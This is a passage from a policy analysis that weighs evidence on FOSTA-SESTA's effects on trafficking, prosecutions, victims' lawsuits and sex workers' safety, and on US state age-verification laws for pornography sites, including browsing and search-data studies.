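The data come mainly from a website where buyers review people who sell sex. The central analysis covers 4,730 reviews of 1,838 people from July 2017 to December 2018. Reviewers choose an age group, and the lowest is 18 to 24, so the site never openly lists anyone as a minor. The researchers assumed that most minors appear in that group and used two methods to identify the most likely ones. In the simpler method, they selected people whom every reviewer had placed in the youngest group. In the other, they estimated each person's year of birth by finding the set of birth years that made all the reported ages most probable. In the basic model, prices rose by 14 percent with the simpler method and 16 percent with the estimated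 ages.

The researchers use supply and demand to infer a change in the number of victims from a change in prices. If the price of something rises relative to the alternatives, either less of it is available or more people want it. The researchers assume that the law did not make more buyers want minors, so they attribute the rise to a smaller supply. They also consider whether the price rise came from adults aged 18 to 24. In that case, they argue, buyers who could no longer find minors may have turned to the youngest adults and pushed up their prices. Under both explanations, fewer minors would be for sale.

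Several checks support the finding that prices rose. The two age groups followed similar trends before the bill passed. When the researchers randomly reassigned ages 1,000 times, very few of the random versions produced an increase as large as the real one. Two advertising sites also added anti-trafficking notices or rules within about two months of the bill's passage, although a site can post a notice without rejecting any ads.

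The interpretation is less certain because nobody knows the true ages of the people in the reviews, so the researchers could not check how well either method identifies minors. They also assume that the law affected adults of different ages equally, but a cautious website operator might remove young-looking adults because it cannot rule out that they are minors. Prices for young-looking adults could then rise even if the number of minors stayed the same.

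The reviews may also have changed. The leading review site blocked American visitors in April 2018, and interest grew in the site that supplied the study's main data. That site's new users may have seen different people or paid different prices. The study adjusts for many listed characteristics, but it does not limit the comparison to people reviewed both before and after. Its lowest estimates are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

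Even if the interpretation is right, the fall in the number of minors sold cannot be calculated from a price rise alone, because it depends on how buyers respond to price. A 10 percent higher price might lead them to buy 10 percent less, or only 3 percent less, in which case traffickers who remain in business earn more than before.

The price study is consistent with the earlier one. Ads for adults could have moved offshore while minors became harder to sell, and the small number of recorded cases might not reflect that change. But the price study is a draft, and its estimates of ages from reviews and quantities from prices are too indirect to establish that the law protected children.

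### Harder investigations

Police also lost a useful source of evidence. A 2019 FBI document cited by GAO stated that the bureau's ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators decreased significantly after Backpage closed. Agents knew how Backpage worked, and although the company hid warning signs in its ads, it generally responded to legal requests for information.

Its successors were less helpful. Many operators moved their servers and registrations to countries where prostitution is legal. Foreign companies may ignore an American request, and a formal request through another government can take months or years. The market also split up, and no single site dominated nationally. More of it moved to boards where buyers review sellers and to "sugar dating" sites, which arrange relationships where one partner pays the other. Investigators had to follow more sites, some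 with opaque payment systems.

GAO based these findings on interviews with officials, internal documents and reports by two organisations that study trafficking. It did not estimate how many victims the police failed to find. Some of the difficulties would probably have arisen anyway, because traffickers' use of social media, dating and messaging apps had been growing since 2014, and encryption and disappearing messages already made evidence harder to collect.

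Brookings' *The Politics of Section 230 Reform* suggests that FOSTA-SESTA may have hindered trafficking investigations. The FBI document supports a narrower claim, because it describes the effects of seizing Backpage rather than the effects of the law. The law may have added to the problem by encouraging other operators to leave the country, but GAO could not separate its effect from that of the seizure.

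### Prosecutions up to 2026

Federal prosecutors rarely used the new felony in its first years. GAO found at least 11 federal criminal cases between 2014 and 2020 against people who controlled commercial sex sites, including three involving Backpage. Only one included a charge under the aggravated version of the felony. An earlier case in Oklahoma included a charge under the basic version, but the judge acquitted the defendant on that charge before it reached the jury.

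Officials told GAO that prosecutors had rarely used the new crime because the law was new and applied only to conduct after April 11, 2018, and because they were already winning cases with racketeering and money laundering charges. That success with existing charges weakens the case that the new crime was necessary. Officials did see some use for it, since its 25-year maximum sentence exceeds the 5, 10 or 20 years typical under the older laws, and an extra charge gives prosecutors another chance of a conviction.

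In the one aggravated case that GAO counted, the owner of CityXGuide pleaded guilty in August 2021, the first guilty plea under FOSTA. In November 2022 a judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $15 million, according to the U.S. Secret Service (2022).

The Backpage prosecution continued under the older laws, with mixed results. In November 2023 a jury convicted two executives, Scott Spear and John Brunst, on dozens of counts. Courthouse News reported that the jury convicted the site's co-founder, Michael Lacey, on one of 86 counts and reached no verdict on 84. Five months later the judge threw out more than half of the three men's convictions, according to Courthouse News' *Backpage executives acquitted of previous prostitution, money laundering convictions*. Spear still received a ten-year sentence. His lawyers argue in Cohen Williams' *CW prepares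 to argue appeal raising matters of first impression* (2025) that he had never seen the ads in question. The free-speech group FIRE and four other organisations supported the three men's appeal in a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

Carl Ferrer, Backpage's former chief executive, received three years of probation in September 2025 and had to pay $40,000 in restitution, according to HWG (2025), the law firm that represented him. These outcomes provide little evidence about FOSTA, but they show that prosecutors could close the largest site and send some of the people behind it to prison without the new law.

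### Why victims' lawsuits still fail

Supporters also hoped that victims could win damages from websites. By March 2021, only one person had sued under the new felony's damages provision, seeking $26 million, and a court had dismissed the case. The Human Trafficking Institute, which studies such cases, told GAO that some victims may not want to relive the trauma and others may lack the money to gather evidence about how a website's owners behaved.

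Victims have also sued under the older trafficking statute, for which FOSTA opened an exception to Section 230. That statute allows claims against anyone who knowingly profited from a venture that they knew, or should have known, was engaged in trafficking. But FOSTA's exception applies only if the website's own conduct broke the criminal law, which requires more than "should have known". A victim might therefore have a valid claim against a careless hotel but not against an equally careless website.

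This gap has protected large platforms. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 shielded Twitter from a young man's trafficking claims. According to NCOSE's *Lessons Learned from FOSTA-SESTA*, Twitter had reviewed sexual abuse material showing him and declined to remove it. NCOSE, an anti-exploitation group whose lawyers represent him, concludes that narrow exceptions to Section 230 are not enough.

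The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc.* on November 3, 2026. The plaintiff alleged that Meta had failed to keep traffickers off Instagram and that its algorithms had connected them with vulnerable people. The court held that Section 230 barred her trafficking claim under both theories, though it revived part of her case under California law. The decision does not set a precedent.

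Supporters of wider liability argue that the lack of successful claims shows Congress set the standard of proof too high. Leary (2026), a law professor at the Catholic University of America, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that platforms disregard safety and often know that their practices exploit young people. A "should have known" standard would give companies more reason to look for trafficking, but also more reason to over-comply. Even under the existing standard, which is harder to meet, Craigslist closed its personals section two days after the Senate vote, before any court had interpreted the law.

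## FOSTA-SESTA: the safety of sex workers

Opponents of FOSTA-SESTA warned that closing advertising sites would endanger adults who sell sex by choice. These adults lost their advertising sites too, although Congress did not write the law for them. Many call themselves sex workers, a term that also covers people who do legal work such as stripping, webcam performance and pornography.

### How online advertising could protect sex workers

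Fear of the police often leaves a woman who looks for clients on the street less than five minutes to vet a man and agree on services, price and limits, according to research cited in Hacking//Hustling's *Erased* (2020), a report led by sex workers. An online ad lets her do most of this before they meet. She can ask him which other sex workers he has seen and contact them, call him at work or run a background check. Some websites also hosted "bad-date lists", where sex workers warned one another about clients who had been violent or had refused to pay. A client's messages also leave a trail for the police, which may deter him from violence.

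An ad can also bring clients to an indoor place the sex worker has chosen. And it can replace an agency or a pimp, who would otherwise take part of her earnings for finding and vetting clients.

Sex workers can lose all of these advantages when a website shuts down. A sex worker who can no longer advertise may return to the street, give a share of her earnings to a third party, or, because she needs the money, accept a client she would once have refused. Warnings also become less useful if users scatter across many sites, because a woman will miss a warning on a site she does not visit.

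But online advertising could also make sex work more dangerous. By enlarging the market, ads can lead to more meetings with strangers, and some murderers found their victims through Craigslist. Pimps can also write ads that make a woman appear to work alone. Theory therefore cannot show whether online ads made sex work safer on balance.

### The opening of Craigslist's erotic services section

The best evidence that sites advertising sex work made women safer is *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?* (Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp, 2024). It estimates that Craigslist's erotic services section reduced female homicides by 12 to 18 percent and reported rapes of women by 7 to 9 percent.

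Craigslist introduced the section in 2002 and opened it in different cities at different times, without announcing it. Some cities had it from the day Craigslist arrived, while others got it months or years later. In an early draft, *Craigslist's Effect on Violence Against Women* (2017), the researchers describe how they used this staggered opening. They took the dates from archived copies of the website and combined them with FBI homicide records for 402 cities from 1995 to 2009. They then used difference-in-differences to compare cities that already had the section with cities that did not. The draft's main model is:

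expected female homicides per 100,000 residents = exp(δ₁ × first ten months + δ₂ × later months + city effect + month effect)

"First ten months" is 1 during the ten months after the section opened in a city and 0 otherwise, and "later months" is 1 from then on. The estimate of δ₂ was −0.192. Since exp(−0.192) is about 0.83, female homicides were eventually about 17 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. The fall appeared only after about ten months, which is plausible because Craigslist email addresses also took about ten months to show up in clients' online reviews of sex workers.

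Several checks support the result. Homicide trends did not differ measurably between the two groups of cities before the section opened. The section had no significant effect on killings of men or on killings of women by acquaintances. Craigslist's arrival in a city did not by itself affect female homicides. In the published version, Cunningham and colleagues also address the bias that staggered openings can cause.

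The size of the effect is less certain. Most cities have no female homicides in a typical month, and the draft's estimates depended heavily on how the researchers handled those zeros. A simple model of the homicide rate gave a fall of 14.6 percent, but two versions that transformed the rate gave only 1.3 and 1.1 percent. The evidence on rape was weaker still, because only the two transformed versions showed a significant fall. A 2019 draft lowered the main homicide estimate to 10 percent and left out the finding on rape, but the published version included it again.

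To find out why violence might have fallen, the researchers analysed 344,561 reviews from a site where clients rate sex workers. After the section opened, more of the sex workers reviewed worked independently of an agency, and more received clients at their own place. Reviews mentioned repeat business more often. Newcomers charged less, and their reviews referred to the street more often, which suggests some had moved indoors from street work.

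Mentions of screening in reviews did not increase, although screening is the benefit that sex workers emphasise most. This is only weak evidence against that benefit, because clients who are turned away do not write reviews, and a woman who moves from street work may screen more than she used to but still less than her new competitors.

Evidence from Rhode Island also suggests that indoor work is safer. The state accidentally decriminalised indoor prostitution. A study cited by Zeng and colleagues found that reported rapes fell by 30 percent and gonorrhoea among women by 40 percent, even though the market grew. But decriminalisation also gave sex workers less reason to fear the police, so the study does not show how much of the decline came from working indoors.

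### Criticisms of the Craigslist study

The main published critique, *Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?* (Feifer, Raphael and Yagci Sokat, 2019), appeared before the final version and addresses the study's two drafts. Its most serious objection is that the study counts killings of all women, few of whom sold sex. The FBI records list only 49 of 31,250 deaths as related to prostitution. Both sides agree that this is a severe undercount, since the police often do not know how a victim earned her living.

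An earlier study of several local datasets estimated that killings of sex workers by clients make up 2.7 percent of female homicides. If that is right, preventing every such killing would have allowed Craigslist to reduce female homicides by only 2.7 percent.

Figures in the 2017 draft lead to a similar limit. The draft cites estimates of 23 full-time female prostitutes per 100,000 residents and 204 workplace homicides a year per 100,000 prostitutes, which together imply about 0.05 killings a year per 100,000 residents. That would be about 3 percent of all female homicides in the cities studied, which had about 1.6 a year per 100,000 residents.

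Cunningham and his co-authors regard the 2.7 percent as a lower bound, and the second calculation leaves out part-time sex workers. But for even a 12 percent fall, the true share would have to be more than four times as high, and Craigslist would have had to prevent every killing of a sex worker. Otherwise, the section must also have protected women who did not sell sex, and there is little direct evidence that it did. The section could plausibly have made sex workers safer, but the published estimate of how many lives it saved is probably too high.

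Some other objections are less convincing. Feifer and colleagues point out that female homicides were already falling across the country, partly because fewer men were killing their partners. But the study accounts for any national decline by comparing cities in the same months. Partner violence would distort the result only if it tended to fall faster in each city soon after the section opened there. The critics also complained that the drafts had not been peer-reviewed, but the final version has since appeared in the *Journal of Human Resources*.

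Feifer and colleagues have a stronger case when they object to treating homicide as a measure of safety. The 2017 draft said the section had created an "overwhelmingly safe environment" for prostitutes, which its data could not show. In a Chicago study they cite, half of the women in escort services reported forced sex. Twenty-one percent said it had happened more than ten times, the same share as among women who worked on the street. Moving indoors might still make a woman safer, but indoor work was clearly dangerous for many.

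A later paper, *Negotiated Safety?* (Tjaden and Makin, 2024), examined Craigslist's successor, Backpage, using data on 120 urban areas from 2004 to 2018. It found fewer female homicides where interest in Backpage was higher. This agrees with the Craigslist result but adds only modest support, because Backpage did not open at random and a regression cannot rule out that areas with more interest in the site differed in other ways that affected homicide.

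### What sex workers reported after April 2018

Hacking//Hustling surveyed two groups about their lives before and after April 2018, when the Justice Department seized Backpage and FOSTA-SESTA became law. It circulated an online survey in sex workers' internet communities, and 98 people answered over one month. It then surveyed 38 people who mainly worked on the street, with help from an organisation in western Massachusetts. *Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020), a short article with the same title as Hacking//Hustling's report, gives the main results.

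| Answer in the online survey | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Had difficulty advertising | 81% |
| Faced more economic instability | 73% |
| Noticed a change in how they reached other sex workers online | 70% |
| Could no longer afford to advertise | 46% |
| Did not know where their next income would come from | 23% |
| Were financially secure | 8% |

Sex work was the main source of income for 79 percent of these respondents, so many had little to fall back on. The article gives no percentages for violence or housing. AVN's *Study*, a report in the adult industry's trade press, states that one in three respondents faced more violence.

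Street-based workers did not feel the same immediate effects. Seventy-eight percent had no bank account, and only 10 percent had ever received payment for sex work through an online processor. This fits the idea that people who relied more on websites lost more when the sites closed. But the two groups also differed in many other ways, including poverty and drug use.

The surveys show that some sex workers lost income and safety tools, and respondents' accounts explain how those losses could put them at risk. However, the surveys cannot show how common this was among all sex workers. People harmed by the closures may have been more likely to respond, which would make the figures too high. The figures could also be too low, because the online survey missed anyone who had lost internet access and may have been less likely to reach people who had left sex work. Even in a random sample of 98,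 a result of one in three would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

It is also hard to say how much of the change the law caused. About a quarter of the online respondents lived outside the United States. The researchers asked about "before/after April 2018" because they could not separate the law's effects from those of losing Backpage or of rules that platforms already had. Without a comparison group, the surveys cannot rule out other causes. Blunt and Wolf conclude that the changes increased exposure to violence "while doing nothing to combat trafficking". The increased exposure to violence is plausible but not proven, and a survey of sex workers' experiences cannot show whether the changes helped combat trafficking.

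Jones (2022), in *FOSTA*, argues that the law did the most harm to marginalised sex workers, including people of colour and transgender people. None of the transgender and non-binary escorts whom Jones interviewed named violence from clients as their main concern, and some worried more about the police. Their answers suggest that screening clients also matters as a way to avoid arrest, though they do not mean that clients were harmless.

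### Over-compliance by other platforms

FOSTA also affected services that did not sell sex ads. Blunt and Wolf report that VerifyHim, a tool for checking clients, was among those that disappeared after the law passed. They say the law is vague enough that it can cover bad-date lists, which warn sex workers about dangerous clients. Because the new felony requires intent, someone who runs a list to prevent assaults would have a reasonable defence. But a prosecutor could argue that the list helps people sell sex, and few volunteers would risk a federal trial.

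Sex workers used these lists to seek help as well as to do business. AIDS United's *Sex Worker Criminalization Landscape Analysis* (2023) says that the law's pressure on platforms shut down many websites that sex workers had used to earn income and communicate with one another. One respondent to the Hacking//Hustling survey said that other sex workers online had taught her everything she knew about staying safe. Yet half of the online respondents said they had become more involved in the sex worker community since the law passed, some because they were more determined to find people in the same position.

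In the largest of these surveys, Melissa Ditmore and her team asked 440 sex workers across the country how they used online platforms and how platform rules and laws such as FOSTA affected their work (described in Reason, 2024). They found that platforms often removed or restricted sex workers' accounts, which reduced the workers' income and made them less safe. The effects differed by race, gender and disability.

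The respondents included people who did phone sex, webcam work and pornography. FOSTA's felony concerns prostitution, so a platform that removes a webcam performer's ordinary account for fear of prosecution is doing more than the law requires.

However, not every removal was a response to FOSTA. One person in the Hacking//Hustling survey lost a PayPal account and its $500 balance in about 2015, three years before the law. A third of the survey's online respondents said a payment processor had removed them, but the figure does not show how many were removed because of FOSTA. Companies may also exclude sexual content to please advertisers or business partners. The law gave them another reason, but nobody has measured how many more removals it led to.

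Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *Deplatforming Sex Workers* reports that two sex workers and five sex worker rights organisations helped develop the 440-person survey, which led to three peer-reviewed articles. Their involvement probably improved the questions and made respondents more willing to answer. But no census of American sex workers exists, so even a survey of this size cannot show that its respondents are typical.

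### Why the closures did not show the opposite effect

Zeng and colleagues found no measurable rise in female homicides or reported rapes after two large sites closed in 2018. The closures should have increased violence if opening one advertising section had reduced it.

One explanation is that online advertising continued after the closures. Craigslist's section appears to have brought people who had worked on the street into the online market. In 2018, by contrast, many sex workers moved to similar sites when Backpage closed.

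Displacement was slow at first, however, so any increase in violence should have been greatest in the spring of 2018. The monthly estimates from Zeng and colleagues are too erratic to test this. In a city that had made average use of the two sites, estimated female homicides were about 20 percent below the usual level in the first month and 58 percent above it in the second. Neither difference is statistically significant.

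The study may also have been too imprecise to detect a rise. If the Craigslist study is right and online ads reduced female homicides by 12 percent (say, from 100 to 88), reversing this would raise them by about 14 percent. But other sites replaced an average of 40 percent of the lost ads over the period, so if safety depends on the number of ads, only 60 percent of the benefit would have disappeared. The table compares the increases expected in each case with the range statistically compatible with the closure data.

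| | Fall after Craigslist's section opened | Expected rise if all the benefit disappeared | Expected rise if 60% disappeared | Range compatible with the closure data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female homicides | 12–18% | 14–22% | 8–13% | −22% to +19% |
| Reported rapes | 7–9% | 8–10% | 5–6% | −3% to +7% |

If the true effect of advertising on homicides is closer to 3 percent, as the critics' figures suggest, a study of this size had almost no chance of detecting the loss of that effect. The rape data are more informative because they narrowly rule out a complete reversal of the earlier fall, though not a partial one.

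The closure study may also have been too short to detect an effect. It covers only nine months after the sites shut, while the benefit of Craigslist's section took about ten months to appear. Zeng and colleagues consider a later effect unlikely because the replacement sites were still growing. They may be right, since a woman can lose her ads overnight even if she took months to start using them.

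Homicide and rape statistics also miss most of the losses that sex workers reported, such as clients refusing to pay, pimps taking a larger share, and women seeing men they would once have turned down. Sex workers who fear arrest may hesitate to report a rape. Critics of the Craigslist study objected that a fall in homicides does not prove that women were safe, and for the same reason, stable homicide figures after 2018 do not prove that the closures did no harm.

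Displacement and imprecise data are enough to explain why the two studies differ. The surveys are good evidence that the 2018 closures and the platforms' response to the law made some sex workers poorer and took away tools they used to protect themselves. For those people the law backfired, although the seizure of Backpage probably caused part of the harm. It is still unknown whether violence against sex workers increased overall.

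A federal study could have narrowed the uncertainty. In December 2019, Senators Warren, Sanders and Wyden co-sponsored a bill that would have required the health department to study how the law and the loss of online platforms had affected sex workers' health and safety. Its sponsors reintroduced it in March 2022, and Woodhull Freedom Foundation (2025) was still campaigning for it three years later.

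## Age checks for pornography in US states

In January 2023 Louisiana became the first US state to require pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and by the end of 2025 another 24 states had similar laws in force. The effects of these laws are easier to measure than those of FOSTA-SESTA, which took effect nationwide at once. Because the state laws began on different dates and half the states had none, researchers could compare states with and without a law.

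### Louisiana's law and its copies

Louisiana's law applies to commercial websites on which more than a third of the material is "harmful to minors", which roughly means that it appeals to a minor's sexual interest and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. These sites must use a digital identity card or another commercial system to confirm that each visitor is an adult. Neither the site nor the company that runs the check may keep identifying information afterwards (Mckendry, 2026, *Murrill*). At first only private individuals could sue, but since August 2023 the state's attorney general has also been able to seek penalties of up to $5,000 a day.

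Most of the other 24 states copied this model closely. According to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), 16 of the 25 laws mention government-issued identification as a way to prove age.

The one-third rule leaves out social media, where many teenagers see pornography and could keep seeing it even if every covered site complied. Brown and colleagues cite a survey of American teenagers who had deliberately viewed pornography. Of these teenagers, 44 percent watched it weekly on pornography sites and 38 percent did so on social media.

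In a 2023 poll, 83 percent of registered voters supported a national version of these laws. Research links adolescents' use of pornography with depressive symptoms, risk-taking and greater acceptance of sexual aggression. But in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) point out that most of this research is correlational. Teenagers who were already struggling may be more likely to watch pornography.

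### Why Pornhub left and its rivals stayed

Pornhub at first obeyed the Louisiana law. The state had an unusually private way to prove age, which revealed to the site only that a visitor was over 18. Pornhub's owners told CNN that traffic from Louisiana still fell by 80 percent, according to Daily Citizen's *Pornhub Quits Texas Over Age Verification Law*. Other states mostly required more intrusive checks, and Pornhub blocked everyone in those states. By May 2026 it was open in only two of the 25 states, Louisiana and Ohio. It argues that Ohio's law, as written, does not require it to check ages.

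The laws required age checks, so a site that blocked adults too was over-complying. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pornhub, as the best-known site, wanted to lead the industry's legal fight and avoid another scandal like the one in 2020 over child sexual abuse material. Its loss of traffic in Louisiana suggests a commercial reason too. If most visitors to a site leave when they meet an age check, the site loses little more by blocking everyone there, and it saves the cost of checking.

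Fear of prosecution was probably also one reason Pornhub blocked users in Texas. The site stayed open there for months after a court let the law take effect in November 2023. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued Pornhub's parent company, Aylo, in February 2024, and Pornhub blocked users in the state 17 days later.

The Czech company that owns the next two largest sites, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. Lang and colleagues expected states to have trouble collecting fines from it. Being foreign cannot be the whole explanation, because Aylo is Canadian. But the Czech company's sites were less prominent, and until 2025 it could hope that the Supreme Court would strike the laws down.

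### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

The Free Speech Coalition, a trade group for the adult industry, challenged the Texas law, arguing that it violated adults' First Amendment rights. It could cite *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on indecent material online because the ban also suppressed speech among adults.

The case depended largely on which test the Court applied. Under strict scrutiny, the usual test for laws that restrict speech because of its content, a state must show that its law serves a compelling interest and uses the least restrictive means. Texas would have had to explain why parental controls on children's devices were not enough. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law only has to advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

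In June 2025 the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, called the requirement "plainly legitimate" (Leathern, *An Update on US Age Verification*). The majority relied on the long tradition of restricting minors' access to sexual material, according to Ford's *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* (2025).

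The majority also considered online checks a modest burden on adults and saw little privacy risk. *Papers, Please*, a study by researchers at Georgia Tech, disputes this. The researchers found that Yoti, the most widely used age-check company, collected enough technical data to recognise a device and passed information to several other companies. One of its methods revealed to a payment processor which site the user was trying to visit, a flaw Yoti says it has fixed. The study showed that people's viewing habits could leak, but did not show that this had happened to anyone.

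### Counting minutes before and after the block

Brown and colleagues provide the best evidence on what the laws changed. They studied the 15 states where the restrictions began early enough to leave two months of data, using browsing records from 2022 to 2024 for the panel of about 550,000 devices described earlier.

For each of these states they built a separate comparison with states that had no block at the time, and then stacked the 15 comparisons in one dataset. Texas, blocked in March 2024, can be compared with Utah in the spring of 2023, when Utah's block began, but Utah cannot be used to judge the change in Texas a year later. The main model is, in simplified form:

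weekly minutes = device effect + week effect + β₁ × first month of block + β₂ × second month of block + error

The device and week effects serve the same purpose as the city and month effects in the study of the Backpage and Craigslist shutdowns. β₂ is the change in weekly minutes by the second month, relative to the month before the block and to the comparison states. A separate term, left out here, measures whether the two groups already differed in earlier weeks. For Pornhub, they differed by only 0.05 minutes.

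| | Weekly minutes before | Change in second month | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | 1.40 | −0.76 | −54% |
| XVideos | 0.97 | +0.32 | +33% |
| XNXX | 0.78 | +0.16 | +20% |
| All other adult sites | 3.20 | −0.21 | −7% |
| All adult sites | 6.34 | −0.50 | −8% |

The averages are low because two thirds of the devices never visited an adult site. The total fell by 5 to 11 percent, allowing for sampling error.

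### How the 50/30/10/10 split arises

To find out why the total fell so little, Brown and colleagues examined the 25 most-used adult sites, which accounted for about three quarters of the time. They separated the sites that had restricted access in states with a law from those that had not. In the table, the figures for the other restricting sites are calculated from the rest by subtraction.

| | Minutes before | Change | Minutes after |
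|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | 1.40 | −0.76 | 0.64 |
| Other sites that restricted access | 0.99 | −0.22 | 0.77 |
| Sites that ignored the laws | 2.29 | +0.49 | 2.78 |
| Total | 4.68 | −0.49 | 4.19 |

People already spent 2.29 of the 4.68 minutes, about 50 percent, on sites that ignored the laws (noncompliance). The laws could directly affect only the other 2.39 minutes. Total time fell by 0.49 minutes (cessation), and time on the sites that ignored the laws rose by 0.49 minutes (substitution), each about 10 percent of the original 4.68 minutes. The remaining 1.41 minutes, about 30 percent, stayed on sites that had restricted access, which Brown and colleagues count as circumvention.

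The circumvention figure is the least certain of the four. The data do not show whether a user was disguising their location, so the researchers inferred the figure from what was left over. Some people may only have looked at Pornhub's notice about the block, and the panel may place a few devices in the wrong state. Neither problem seems large. The estimates barely changed when the researchers dropped areas that cross state borders, and visits to the notice should have fallen as people learned of the block.

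A bigger problem is that some of the other restricting sites let adults in after an age check, and the study counts that lawful use as circumvention. Brown and colleagues consider this unimportant because Pornhub, which offered no check in the blocked states, dominated the group. But by their figures, Pornhub accounted for only 59 percent of the group's time before the block and less than half of the time that remained afterward. They also checked which sites had restrictions in May 2026, although the browsing data end in December 2024. If a site added its checks in 2025, the study may count ordinary visits from 2024 as circumvention. Pornhub's remaining 0.64 minutes are 14 percent of the total, so the share of circumvention could be between about 14 and 30 percent. The estimate of cessation does not depend on this.

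Reason reports that critics warn the laws drive people to sites outside American standards. Brown and colleagues tracked more than 200,000 adult sites outside the top 25 and found no measurable move to fringe sites. Nearly all the browsing that shifted went to XVideos and XNXX, which were already among the most popular sites. Browsing times can't show whether those two are more harmful than Pornhub.

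Some of the viewing time counted as having stopped may have moved to social media. Estimated use of TikTok and Reddit rose, but the figures are imprecise. The estimated changes on TikTok, Reddit and X together equal less than half of the time lost from adult sites.

The lack of data on private browsing probably does not distort the comparison between states. A private window does not get past a state block, so people had no obvious reason to use one more often after a law took effect. Use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine marketed for its privacy, did not rise. But people who browse privately may have responded differently from those in the data.

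### Two indirect tests for minors

The panel contains no minors' devices, and the two indirect tests mentioned earlier conflict on how the laws affect minors. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them evaded the blocks. If teenagers have the same skills, the laws should affect them less than the average adult. But the drop was larger on desktop computers in households with children, which suggests a larger effect on minors if they did some of the browsing there.

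Both results could be right. A 17-year-old with a private phone may behave like a 20-year-old, while a 12-year-old on the family computer may not know another site to try. But the second result could also come from the parents, who may respond to a block differently from childless adults. The statistical evidence for both differences is weak (p = 0.045 and p = 0.026), and the researchers compared many subgroups, so one or two such results could arise by chance. Direct records of children's browsing come from Britain, not from these states.

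### Why search data cannot give shares

Before the browsing study appeared, most of the evidence came from Google Trends. Lang and colleagues used it to build a synthetic control for the states with laws, and published their method in advance so that they could not choose a convenient one later. The final version, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, reports changes over the three months after a law took effect:

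| Search term | Change |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |

A VPN, or virtual private network, can hide a user's location. The results held up across 3,200 alternative versions of the analysis. Searches for Pornhub and XVideos also closely track visits to the sites, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.81 respectively, so the directions of change are credible.

The sizes of the changes are harder to interpret, because Google Trends scales each term to its own busiest week, which it sets at 100. If site A had a million searches in its busiest week and site B had 400,000, a 30-point fall for A is a loss of 300,000 searches, while a 30-point rise for B is a gain of only 120,000. In the first month, Pornhub lost a total of 139.7 points and XVideos gained 137, but this doesn't mean that searches for XVideos rose by as much as searches for Pornhub fell. In the first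 month of the browsing data, Pornhub lost 0.58 minutes a week per device and XVideos gained only 0.20.

Searches for VPNs are even harder to convert into a rate of evasion. One search may lead to months of use, people who already have a VPN do not need to search for one, and many people want one for other reasons. Ford found that these searches rose by about 47 percent in the week of a block and stayed high for about 20 weeks. They may have declined later because people gave up evading the blocks or because they had found what they needed. Searches for "free porn" rose by about 30 percent and stayed about 25 percent higher, which suggests lasting interest in alternatives but does not show how many people found one.

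Traffic data come closer to measuring use. Brown and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Agarwal and others that compared visits to 24 popular adult sites in five states with laws and ten without. It also found that people moved to sites that ignored the laws and that total visits fell. But it counted visits instead of minutes and could not track individuals. If its data located visitors by IP address, it may also have counted some people who got around the laws as having stopped visiting, as search data can.

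### Is a partial reduction worthwhile?

Supporters can reasonably argue that a law can be useful without stopping everyone. Few people consider age limits for alcohol pointless, even though shops sometimes sell it to teenagers. A fall of 8 to 10 percent among adults, whom the laws were not meant to stop, might also accompany a larger fall among children. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) reports that use of VPNs, which can get around the checks, rose significantly among adults in some places, but it finds no evidence of a similar rise among children.

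Total minutes may also fail to show the most important benefit, which is keeping children from coming across pornography for the first time. Among devices used to visit adult sites, the third with the most viewing time averaged 36.8 minutes a week, and the third with the least averaged 0.13 minutes. The total therefore mostly reflects heavy users, and it would hardly change even if the laws prevented many 11-year-olds from having that first exposure.

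They probably did not prevent many such encounters, however, because sites without age checks remain easy to find. In June 2026 Pornhub searched for "free porn" on three search engines and reported that 24 of the 30 leading results had no age check. Pornhub has an interest in this argument, since it wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to check ages on devices instead. But an independent Georgia Tech survey in August 2025 also suggests low compliance. It detected age-check software on only 14.8 percent of self-described adult sites in Texas and 13.7 percent in Georgia. These figures are minimums, because the survey looked for 30 known products and could miss other checks.

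Any benefit to minors also has to be weighed against the cost to adults. Ford proposes that a law is worthwhile only if

α × m × h > β × a × b

Here m and a are the numbers of minors and adults who use pornography, α and β are the shares of each group that the law deters, h is the harm each deterred minor avoids, and b is the benefit each deterred adult loses. Ford estimates that there are about 25 adult users for every user aged 13 to 17. If a law deters the same share of both groups, it does more good than harm only if h is more than about 25 times b.

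Ford thinks minors are at least as good as adults at evading the laws, and concludes that the laws probably do more harm than good. But nobody has measured the four quantities except for the numbers of users, and many parents would accept a ratio of 25 to 1. The calculation also leaves out children under 13. An adult who loses access to Pornhub can use XVideos instead, so the open sites that weaken the protection for minors also reduce the burden on adults.

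This formula leaves out some harms. Ford warns that people who turn to free VPNs may install malicious software. He cites a criminal network, dismantled in 2024, that had infected computers through at least 18 fake VPN apps, but he does not estimate how many people the age-check laws exposed to such software. Mithani (2025) reports in *Age verification on porn sites is putting queer adult industry workers at risk* that performers lost income and some went out of business. Georgia Tech also found age-check software on more than 500 websites visited from New York, which had no age-check law.

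On present evidence, the laws modestly reduced adults' use of pornography, and their effect on minors is unknown. No study shows that they left minors worse off, so the criticism that they had little effect on minors is better supported than the criticism that they backfired. The laws did backfire for adults in the 23 blocked states, who lost lawful access to the largest site.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

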